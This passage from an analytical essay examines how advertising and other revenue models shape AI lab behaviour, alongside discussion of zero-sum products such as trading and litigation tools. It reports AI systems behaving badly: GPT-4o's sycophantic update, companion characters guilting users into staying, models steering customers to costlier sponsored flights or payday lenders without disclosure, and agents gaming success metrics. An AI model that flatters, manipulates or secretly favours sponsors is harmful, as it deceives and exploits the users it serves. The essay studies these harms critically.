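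OpenAI had already published principles for advertising in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). It promised to keep ads separate from answers, keep conversations private from advertisers, let users turn off personalization, and always offer a version without ads. It also said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

Hitzig expected the first ads to follow these principles but doubted that later ones would, because advertising gives OpenAI a growing financial reason to break its own rules. Facebook once promised its users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and later withdrew the vote. The US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes Facebook had presented as giving users more control had made private information public.

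OpenAI's actions since then are consistent with both accounts. It first planned to choose ads based on the current conversation. By August, its system could also draw on a user's wider activity in ChatGPT, depending on the country and the user's settings. The January principles allowed for personalization, so OpenAI did not break them, but it now uses more personal information to sell ads than it did in the first test.

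Hitzig proposes three alternatives. One is a surcharge on businesses that use AI to do work they once paid employees to do. The money would subsidize access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for poor households.

The surcharge would not have to be very large today. OpenAI's business revenue was about $5 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $20 billion a year, so a 10% surcharge would replace $2 billion of advertising. But if only OpenAI charged it, some customers would move to Anthropic, which has far fewer free users to support. The telephone fund avoids this problem because the law makes every carrier contribute. A surcharge on AI would probably need a similar law, and no tolerable surcharge could replace $100 billion of advertising.

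Hitzig's second proposal is to keep the ads but give an independent board binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations to target them. The board would include outside experts and representatives of users. She points to Germany, where workers can hold up to half the seats on a large company's supervisory board, and to Meta's Oversight Board, whose rulings on content Meta has agreed to follow.

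The third is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in their interests. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, store their health data there and decide case by case whether researchers may use it. A trust or a board would limit how OpenAI could make money without providing another source of funds, so OpenAI has little reason to create one voluntarily.

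### What the other labs do

Anthropic promised on February 4, 2026 that Claude would stay free of ads. Its *Claude is a space to think* rules out sponsored links beside conversations, paid product placements, and advertiser influence on Claude's answers. The company said that many conversations are sensitive or deeply personal, and that depending on ads would give it a reason to optimize for engagement, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free*. Four days later, Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials with the line "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude."

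The pledge costs Anthropic little. If Claude had 100 million free users and earned $2.50 a year from each, that would be $250 million, or 0.4% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The publicity may well have been worth more. Anthropic could also change the policy, and keeping it would be a better test of the company's principles if Claude had a billion free users.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Ads in its chatbot | Entertainment and adult content |
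|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Subscriptions and business use | Yes, since February 2026 | Closed Sora and shelved adult mode |
| Anthropic | Business use | No, with a public pledge | None |
| Google | Ads, mainly in search | None in the Gemini app as of June 2026 | Veo, a video generator aimed at professionals |
| Meta | Ads on Facebook and Instagram | Uses chats to choose ads on its other services | Vibes video feed |
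| xAI | Subscriptions, and ads on X | Elon Musk has proposed them for Grok | "Spicy" mode in Grok |

Two days before OpenAI's announcement, Google said it had no current plans for ads in Gemini, according to Fortune (2026). Google can wait because it already sells ads in search, including beside AI-written summaries. A free Gemini can be worthwhile without ads if it keeps people using Google's other services.

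Unlike Anthropic, Meta already sells advertising, so an AI product that keeps people on its apps fits its existing business. Since December 2025, Meta has also used people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalize the ads it shows them elsewhere.

Musk's xAI has gone furthest with sexual content. Its chatbot, Grok, has fewer restrictions than ChatGPT, as TechSpot notes. People have used Grok to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Such harm can make adult content a poor investment for a company that also wants to sell to banks and hospitals.

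### Did unpaid discoveries push OpenAI into advertising?

A direct link is unlikely because OpenAI announced the ads about seven months before it published its solutions to ten open mathematics problems, and almost eight months before the Navier–Stokes proof. It may have expected future discoveries to earn little, but it had not yet spent money on these results.

OpenAI's mathematical results were cheap compared with the rest of its spending. At $2 billion a year, ads bring in about $5.5 million a day, so a little over a day of ad revenue would cover the $6.5 million list-price estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof. If OpenAI had earned $1 million from each of its 372 families of mathematical results, the total would have covered about 3% of its adjusted loss in one quarter. The loss comes mainly from training and running models for hundreds of millions of people.

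Altman made a weaker claim when he defended Sora, and it is harder to dismiss. He was talking about the capital needed to build AI that can do science, including the cost of training the models. If discoveries earned tens of billions of dollars a year, OpenAI would need other income less. But about a billion people would still use ChatGPT without paying, and OpenAI could still make billions by showing them ads.

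Other companies' choices also suggest that the size of the free audience matters more than unpaid research in whether a company runs ads. Microsoft, which is very profitable, put ads in its Copilot chatbot before OpenAI put them in ChatGPT, according to Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. Anthropic gives away discoveries and owes enormous sums for computing, yet it has no ads. Altman responded to the Super Bowl commercials by saying that OpenAI had a different problem to solve, because so many more people used ChatGPT for free.

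The need for money probably affected the timing of OpenAI's ads. In early December 2025 Altman declared a "red alert" over growing competition and postponed work on advertising. Six weeks later OpenAI announced the ads, a change that heise online's *OpenAI Triples Computing Power and Revenue* attributes to OpenAI's losses. The company's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier, according to Reuters' *OpenAI CFO says annualized revenue crosses $20 billion in 2025* (2026), but its costs were growing too.

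OpenAI treated Sora and ChatGPT advertising differently because their costs are different. Every Sora video used chips that could have served a paying customer. An ad in ChatGPT appears beside an answer that OpenAI was going to give away anyway, so nearly all the income is extra. A company short of money therefore has good reason to close Sora and expand advertising.

Google has not put ads in Gemini, though Gemini also has a huge free audience and Google knows more about selling ads than OpenAI does. This makes Google the main counterexample to the idea that any company with so many free users would show them ads. If Gemini gets ads while Google is still highly profitable, it will be harder to attribute OpenAI's ads to a shortage of money.

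## Does earning from attention change how a model behaves?

Ordinary product decisions can lead a lab, in four steps, to a model that holds people's attention, even if the lab never asked for one.

1. Managers turn a revenue target into a metric they can check every day, such as how many users come back the next day.
2. The lab runs an A/B test, in which some users get a new version of the model while others keep the old one, and compares the two groups.
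3. It uses people's ratings of individual answers to train the next version.
4. It releases the version that people rate most highly or return to most often.

The third step acts on the model most directly. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, the lab scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a user asks whether to quit a steady job to sell a doubtful invention. A candid answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total, the candid answer wins 0.82 to 0.66. If the two scores count equally, the flattering answer wins 0.75 to 0.70.

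### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users when this did not serve them. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

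The GPT-4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. According to *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, considered it risky to train on thumbs-up data at all.

Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, so OpenAI went with the users' reaction. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public explanation, reposted in *Sycophancy in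 GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI also measures how much people use each version in its A/B tests, but its account leaves out the results. In November 2025 The New York Times reported, citing employees, that users who got the new version were more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found that version too prone to keep conversations going. The newspaper also described an internal goal from October 2025 to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

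The episode follows the four steps closely. We can't tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish separate tests of each change.

ChatGPT had no ads at the time. OpenAI's consumer income came from subscriptions, and each message from a free user cost it money. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many people, including some paying users, complained that they missed the old model, and the company restored it for subscribers within days.

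### Do people return to a model that flatters them?

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. Other Reddit users had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases.

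The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. They instructed an agreeable version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable, and another version to treat them as unreasonable.

People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. In a separate experiment, 804 people read a fixed answer to someone else's dilemma, and the agreeable answer again raised their likelihood of returning by 13%.

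The comparison probably exaggerates the appeal of flattery. The second version's instructions described the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so some participants may have been avoiding harsh criticism rather than seeking flattery. Participants also reported only what they intended to do. The employees' account of GPT-4o is weaker evidence in most ways, but it concerns people who did come back.

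Participants called the agreeable model "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the other model. A lab that relies on user ratings is therefore unlikely to find out that its model has started to flatter users.

### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companion apps offer an ongoing relationship with an AI character. Some users say goodbye before they leave, which gives the character a chance to persuade them to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, said goodbye and recorded the response. The researchers collected 1,200 farewells this way.

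In five of the six apps, characters used one of six manipulative tactics in an average of 37% of farewells. Some tried guilt ("You're leaving already?"), and others tried curiosity, for instance by offering to show the user a selfie. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used these tactics.

PolyBuzz and Talkie, which both showed ads, had the highest rates, at 59% and 57%. Chai also showed ads, but its rate was about 14%, less than half the 31% of Replika, which had no ads and sold subscriptions and extras. Six apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from the other differences between them, but Replika shows that an app can try to hold on to its users without selling ads.

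De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative farewells increased engagement with the chatbot after people said goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. The same tactics made them more inclined to quit the app and to criticize it to others.

Whether a company adopts such tactics could therefore depend on how long its tests run. A two-week A/B test would record the extra messages, but might end before the annoyed users canceled.

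### When a sponsor wants the model's recommendation

Advertising adds a third party that wants the model to favor its products. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The instructions encouraged each model to favor certain airlines but left it free to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

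| Model | Recommended the costlier sponsored flight | Mentioned a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 98% |

The last column comes from a second test, in which the customer had already asked to book a particular flight with another airline. It covers only the cases where the model brought up a sponsored flight anyway. GPT-5.1 did this 88% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was the least likely of the five models to recommend the expensive flight, but it almost never disclosed a sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights in any model's answers.

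On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The size of the airline's commission had a less consistent effect. An instruction to serve only the customer made many models favor the sponsor less, but it made GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini favor the sponsor more. Those two often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

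These tests measure how far a model favors sponsors after being told that the company would like them to do well. They don't test whether ad revenue changes the models a company trains, but they suggest that most models would largely comply if a company decided to put sponsors into their answers.

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. They also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% for the open-weight models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI models.

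The defense is less useful to someone who doesn't know they need to compare. In another test, a user described financial distress, and the instructions named payday lenders as sponsors. The open-weight models promoted a lender in 96% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all of them. Maier and colleagues think only better safety training can fix this.

Newer models were not reliably better. Qwen3.5-9B, released in February 2026, recommended the sponsored flight in 81% of trials, and a larger Qwen model from April did so in 73%, compared with 61% for the much older GPT-3.5. Small errors in a test can also change the results greatly. In the first attempt by Maier and colleagues, the judging model ran out of tokens before giving its verdict, and the resulting rate was 4.7% instead of the expected 65% or so. None of these experiments covers the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released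 in the second half of 2026.

### Do sponsored answers work on people?

A sponsored recommendation matters more if people follow it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. The researchers randomly selected a fifth of the books to be sponsored and promoted them in five ways. Each chatbot ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, or the Chinese models DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B.

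| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting the promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first and described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

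The gap between the first two rows could be due to chance. The effect came from persuasion, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant either, so the labels may not have weakened the persuasion.

People did not seem to feel cheated. Those whom a chatbot had persuaded were as likely as anyone else to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points. The stakes were very low, though, and people might be more careful with a flight or a loan.

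These results give a rough estimate of the revenue lost by keeping ads out of answers. If advertisers paid a dollar for each sponsored book that people chose, 1,000 shoppers would bring in $268 when the chatbot only listed those books first, and $612 when it argued for them.

### How ChatGPT selects ads

OpenAI places ads below ChatGPT's answers and uses separate systems to choose the ads and write the answers (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026).

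1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads that match.
2. A language model trained for the purpose reads the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Other checks remove ads that break the rules, don't fit the conversation or have used up their budgets.
4. An auction chooses the winner and sets the price.
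5. A different model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below the answer. If it arrives too late, ChatGPT leaves it out.

OpenAI uses a relevance-weighted second-price auction, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). In a typical auction of this kind, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score. If a bank bids $4 with a relevance of 0.5 and a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.9, their totals are 2.0 and 2.7, so the grocer wins. The grocer pays only what it needed to match the bank, which is 2.0 / 0.9, or $2.22. An irrelevant advertiser can still win, but it has to pay much more.

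OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* explained that during the test phase, the system also considered how the user had reacted to earlier ads. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. They cannot "shape, rank, or alter" an answer, according to the company's help page, as quoted in TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US*.

If the system works as OpenAI describes, the model that writes the answer has no list of sponsors, so it can't favor them in the way Wu and colleagues tested.

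### What the separation leaves open

Even if the answering model has no connection to the ad system, OpenAI could still train it to keep people talking. At $25 per thousand views, each ad view earns 2.5 cents, while a short answer from GPT-5.6 Luna costs about a tenth of a cent. The extra answers in a longer conversation therefore cover their cost if at least one in 25 comes with an ad. Before OpenAI sold ads, each extra answer to a free user only added to its costs.

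OpenAI has promised not to optimize for time spent in ChatGPT, but separate code can't enforce that promise. The people who choose which model to release could break it just by picking the version with the best usage figures, as they seem to have done with GPT-4o.

Ads can also reach the answering model through an "Ask ChatGPT" button, which lets the model read an ad and comment on it, according to MediaPost's *Simo: How OpenAI Ads, Adult Mode Will Work*. OpenAI's Fidji Simo expected this to reinforce the model's neutrality. It might, if the model will tell people when an advertised product is a poor choice. But the model is then advising users about a company that pays OpenAI, the conflict that the separation was meant to avoid.

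Ads can also reach a model through the tools that AI agents often use but other companies operate, such as a product search service. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool services that put ads in the results they return. The model reads those results before it answers, and the ads don't go through OpenAI's auction.

An ad can exploit what a user has just revealed even if it has no effect on the answer. For example, someone who asks about unpaid bills may get careful, impartial advice with a loan offer underneath. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was allowing some health and finance ads and had changed its advertising rules four times since March.

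The boundary between ads and answers may also move. In October, OpenAI introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that advertisers won't be satisfied with a labeled box for long, and that ads may end up inside the answers. It cites Simo's suggestion that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions before buying. Salvi and colleagues' results explain why advertisers would want this, since a chatbot that argued for a product was more than twice as effective as one that only listed it first.

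### The distortions that other revenue models invite

Every way of charging for a model gives the lab some reason to make it worse for the user.

| Revenue model | What earns the lab more | Behavior it invites | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | More ad views, clicks and purchases | Longer conversations and advice that favors sponsors | Users who lose trust and leave |
| Subscriptions | Customers who keep paying but use little computing | Flattery, obstacles to canceling, and cheaper models for heavy users | Rivals that are easy to switch to |
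| Per-token billing | Longer answers and more steps by agents | Padding and unnecessary work | Customers who watch their bills |
| Payment by outcome | More results that count as successes | Gaming the definition of success | Audits and repeat business |

The experiments on flattery and sponsorship bear on the first two rows. The other two rest mainly on reasoning about incentives.

Subscriptions and advertising both reward a lab for keeping users attached to its model. A lab that depends on ads also benefits when those users ask more questions, while a lab that charges a flat subscription benefits when they ask fewer. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $2 of computing, the lab keeps $18. If the subscriber uses $30, the lab loses $10.

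With per-token billing at $20 per million tokens, an agent that uses 200,000 tokens to finish a job earns the lab $4, twice as much as one that uses 100,000. The lab has less reason to reduce wasted tokens, at least until a rival does. Businesses can notice this more easily than individuals because they can compare the cost of the same job on two models.

Payment by outcome comes closest to charging for what the customer wants. But the outcome can be poorly defined, as with the customer-service agents that can earn money by closing complaints they haven't resolved. This is less of a risk for a customer who can easily check the work, for example by running a program's tests.

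### Is advertising a separate cause?

Advertising is one of several causes of behavior that holds users' attention. OpenAI released its most notoriously flattering model when ChatGPT had no ads, and Replika's characters pleaded with users to stay even though the app showed no ads. Both companies stood to gain when people came back. A lab that dropped ads would still have that motive if it sold subscriptions or needed a growing audience to impress investors.

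Advertising strengthens the motive, because free users become profitable in proportion to how much they use the product. This matters most at OpenAI, where more than a billion people use ChatGPT without paying.

Unlike subscription fees, advertising and similar commissions give a lab a reason to favor sponsors in its model's advice, such as by recommending one airline over another. OpenAI's separate ad system is a safeguard against this, though the evidence that it works comes mostly from OpenAI.

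Outsiders could check part of this. OpenAI shows ads to adults on its free and Go plans but not to Plus or Pro subscribers, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. Researchers could ask the same model the same questions on both kinds of account and compare how long the answers are, how often they end by inviting another question, and which products they recommend. A persistent difference would suggest that ads are affecting the answers. If there were no difference, OpenAI might still be making the model more engaging for all users.

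## Are labs drawn to products whose gains are other people's losses?

A lab can serve its customers faithfully and still add little to the world if their gains are other people's losses. Software that lets a fund buy shares a moment before everyone else is almost purely zero-sum. The fund will pay well for it, so a lab short of research money may be tempted to build it.

### Knowing something first

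*The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) distinguishes discovery from foreknowledge. Discovery means finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a physical law or the millionth digit of π. Foreknowledge means learning early what everyone will soon see, such as next year's weather.

To show how someone can profit from foreknowledge, Hirshleifer imagines a community in which each person will have 200 bushels of corn next year if the harvest is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims to next year's corn. A claim to one bushel costs 0.3 bushels of today's corn if it pays out only after a good harvest, and 0.5 if it pays out only after a bad one. Someone who secretly learns that the harvest will be good can sell claims to 80 bad-year bushels, which are about to become worthless, for 40 bushels today, and use those to buy claims to another 133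 good-year bushels. That person ends up with 333 bushels instead of 200, and the neighbors have 133 fewer between them.

The forecast doesn't make the harvest any bigger. If everyone had heard it at the same time, nobody would have bought the bad-year claims, and each person would have ended up with 200 bushels. The community as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay a lot to be the only person who has it.

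A forecast helps the community when people can act on it. Suppose each person can invest a bushel today to get either 25 more bushels after a good harvest or 24 more after a bad one. At market prices, the first option is worth 7.5 bushels and the second is worth 12, so everyone prepares for a bad year. A public forecast of a good harvest would lead them all to switch. If the forecast were secret, even the forecaster would still prepare for a bad year, because the 24 bad-year bushels would still sell for 12.

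A discovery can bring foreknowledge too. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin in 1794 and spent years trying to stop people from copying it, mostly without success. Hirshleifer points out that Whitney could have speculated on cotton land, since he knew before anyone else that the machine would affect its price.

An AI lab could similarly trade on a discovery it can't charge for, and would then have a reason to publish it after placing its bets. But the profit depends on how far prices move, which may have little to do with how useful the discovery is, and a theorem that moves no prices would still earn the lab nothing.

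### The speed race in trading

Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, argues that every society has ambitious people, and that what they do depends largely on what their society rewards. In ancient Rome, a man could grow rich respectably from land, lending or public office, but not from industry. Roman writers told of an inventor who showed the emperor Tiberius a sample of unbreakable glass. After learning that nobody else knew the secret, Tiberius had the man beheaded so that gold would keep its value.

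Baumol's modern examples include lawsuits and corporate takeovers. American companies could win triple damages in antitrust cases, which encouraged them to sue their competitors. Japanese companies first needed permission from a government commission, which rarely gave it. Baumol does not think his historical evidence is conclusive.

High-speed trading provides better measurements. The same basket of 500 American stocks trades as a futures contract in Chicago and as a fund in New York. When the price moves in Chicago, the trader whose order reaches New York first can trade there at the old price. In 2010, a private company completed a $300 million cable between the two cities, which cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) uses the cable to illustrate the cost of the race to trade first.

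The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied this pair of markets in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Between 2005 and 2011, as traders spent heavily to become faster, the time that a typical price gap lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the typical profit from each gap hardly changed. The economists estimated the total profit available from these gaps at about $75 million a year for this one pair.

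Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) estimated in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* that high-frequency traders race one another for about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, they used 2.2 billion messages that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015. The messages include failed attempts to trade, so the economists could see who lost each race as well as who won.

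Traders raced about once a minute to trade shares in each of the largest British companies, and a race typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses. The races cost investors about 50 cents on every $10,000 of shares traded, because dealers who expect to lose some races charge everyone a little more. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%. Budish, Cramton and Shim had proposed ending them by collecting orders for a fraction of a second and then filling them all at one price, so that being slightly faster is no help.

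Defenders of high-speed trading reply that it makes markets more efficient and easier to trade in, as Romero notes. Hirshleifer's example suggests that this is a good defense when better prices change what people build. If a fund works out that the world will run short of memory chips and buys shares in a chipmaker, the higher share price can help the company raise money for a factory. But getting a price right ten millionths of a second sooner doesn't change what anyone builds.

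AI labs have little to gain from the very fastest trading races. A language model takes far longer to write a single word than these races last, and the total of $5 billion at stake is only about 7% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. A model that predicts prices over hours or days could be more profitable, and some of those predictions would also be more useful to the economy.

### Dividing a lab's computing power

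Suppose a lab can spend its computing power on three projects. For each project, the last column of the table shows what the lab would earn by spending all of it on that project.

| Project | Value to society | Share the lab captures | Lab's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific discovery | $1,000 million | 0.2% | $2 million |
| Business tool | $150 million | 20% | $30 million |
| Litigation tool | none | – | $50 million |

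The $50 million comes from two companies that are suing each other over $100 million. Each company's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending on the tool. If one spends $25 million, the other does best by also spending $25 million. That gives it an even chance, worth $50 million, and leaves it with an expected $25 million. Spending $35 million would raise its chance to 58% but leave it with an expected $23 million, and spending $15 million would leave it with an expected $22.5 million.

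Each company therefore pays $25 million and has the same chance of winning as if neither had bought the tool. Assuming for simplicity that the tool costs nothing to run, the lab gains $50 million and its customers lose the same amount.

Suppose also that each project has diminishing returns, so that four times the computing power doubles the result. If project i would earn kᵢ with all the computing power, it earns kᵢ√xᵢ with a share xᵢ. The lab's total profit is highest when

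xᵢ = kᵢ² / (k₁² + k₂² + k₃²).

The squares are 4, 900 and 2,500, so the lab gives 73% of its computing power to the litigation tool, 26% to the business tool and 0.1% to the discovery. It earns $58 million. Society gets $111 million of value, compared with $1 billion if the lab had put everything into the discovery.

The business tool would get more computing power than the litigation tool if it earned the lab more than $50 million, which would require the lab to capture more than a third of the value the tool creates. The same would happen if the lawsuits were small enough. The lab collects half of the amount in dispute, so a $50 million lawsuit would bring in $25 million, less than the business tool's $30 million.

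The lab captures only a small share of the discovery's value, but that doesn't affect its choice between the litigation tool and the business tool. Even if the discovery earned nothing, the lab would still give the litigation tool almost three times as much computing power as the business tool, because that ratio depends only on what those two earn. A lab that cares only about profit would build the litigation tool whether or not its discoveries were free.

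The funding gap matters more to a lab that would rather not sell such a product. Without the litigation tool, this lab can earn at most about $30 million. If its costs are $40 million, it has to sell the tool anyway, spend less or find money elsewhere.

Competition among labs may also make contests more attractive to them, because customers in a contest are less willing to settle for a cheap open-weight model. A company in a $100 million lawsuit would pay up to $1 million to raise its chance of winning by one percentage point, and it would worry about its opponent buying the better model. If a price war cut the business tool's capture share to 10% and left the litigation tool's unchanged, the litigation tool's share of the computing power would rise from 73% to 92%. But if several labs sold equally good litigation models, competition would drive down the price of those too.

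### DeepSeek's hedge fund

Trading profits funded the first years of DeepSeek, the Chinese lab known for its open-weight models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to predict markets. Ma (2025) reports in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021, two years before he started DeepSeek.

The fund High-Flyer paid DeepSeek's bills for three years, and the lab took no outside money, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). High-Flyer could afford it. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026) put its average return at 56.6% in 2025, on more than 70 billion yuan of investments. It reportedly made a profit of about 5 billion yuan a year, or roughly $740 million, according to 虎嗅网's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026).

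DeepSeek earns little by comparison. In the first seven months of 2026, it had revenue of 475 million yuan and lost 715 million. Many companies download its free models and run them on their own machines without paying DeepSeek. A year of High-Flyer's reported profit would cover about four years of losses at that rate.

But trading is an unsteady source of money. In July 2026, all nine High-Flyer funds with published results fell by more than 20%, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026). DeepSeek also needed more money. Larger companies were hiring away its researchers, whose stock options had no market price, and it was planning a data center with at least 160,000 Huawei chips.

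DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026. It raised around 50 billion yuan, about 20 billion of it from its founder, Liang (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*). In October it reportedly raised about $15 billion more (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*). Investors in the second round have no votes (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*), so Liang can probably keep giving models away if he wants to.

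A fund that beats the market does so mainly at the expense of traders who do worse, although some of its trades may also make prices more accurate. DeepSeek is therefore an example of a largely zero-sum business funding something that anyone can use. High-Flyer was a trading firm before Liang moved some of its profits into research, so this isn't a case of a lab turning to trading because it needed money. In Baumol's terms, Liang moved talent toward productive work.

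DeepSeek also had an opportunity like Whitney's. Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model, as investors wondered whether labs would need so many chips. The final stage of training R1 had cost about $294,000. Anyone who foresaw the fall could have earned that much by betting less than $2 million against Nvidia.

No public evidence shows that High-Flyer made such a bet. Its known investments in 2026 include stakes in the memory-chip maker CXMT and the robot maker Unitree, and nearly half of that year's allocations went to companies in or around the chip industry, according to Channelchek's *DeepSeek’s Founder Is Playing a Different Game With His Hedge Fund*. Someone who believes in AI would naturally make these investments, so they do not show that the fund used private knowledge of DeepSeek's plans.

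### Advertising, lawsuits, politics and defense

Advertising is the easiest of these businesses to find in a lab's accounts, because OpenAI reports how much advertising it sells in ChatGPT. Some advertising is zero-sum. If two airlines advertise to a traveler who would have flown with one of them anyway, the ads mostly move a fare from one to the other. After the United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio in 1971, tobacco companies spent less on advertising and their profits rose, which suggests that much of their advertising had only canceled out their rivals' ads. But an ad that tells someone about a product they didn't know existed can leave both buyer and seller better off.

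Legal software is harder to classify. Anthropic sells Claude for Legal, and much legal work, such as checking a contract before both sides sign it, prevents disputes. Lawsuits can also do more than move money, because the threat of being sued discourages companies from cheating their customers. Baumol himself cautions that antitrust suits are sometimes legitimate and can raise productivity. The wasteful part is what each side spends only to match the other, and a lab's accounts do not show how much of its revenue comes from that spending.

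Models can already persuade people about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to reduce accuracy.

A lab could sell this skill to both sides of an election, much like the litigation tool, but the market is fairly small. Candidates and outside groups spent roughly $15 billion on the American federal elections of 2024 over two years. A tenth of that would bring labs $750 million a year, a quarter of ChatGPT's annualized ad revenue after Cyber Monday. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies also prohibit political campaigning and lobbying with its models.

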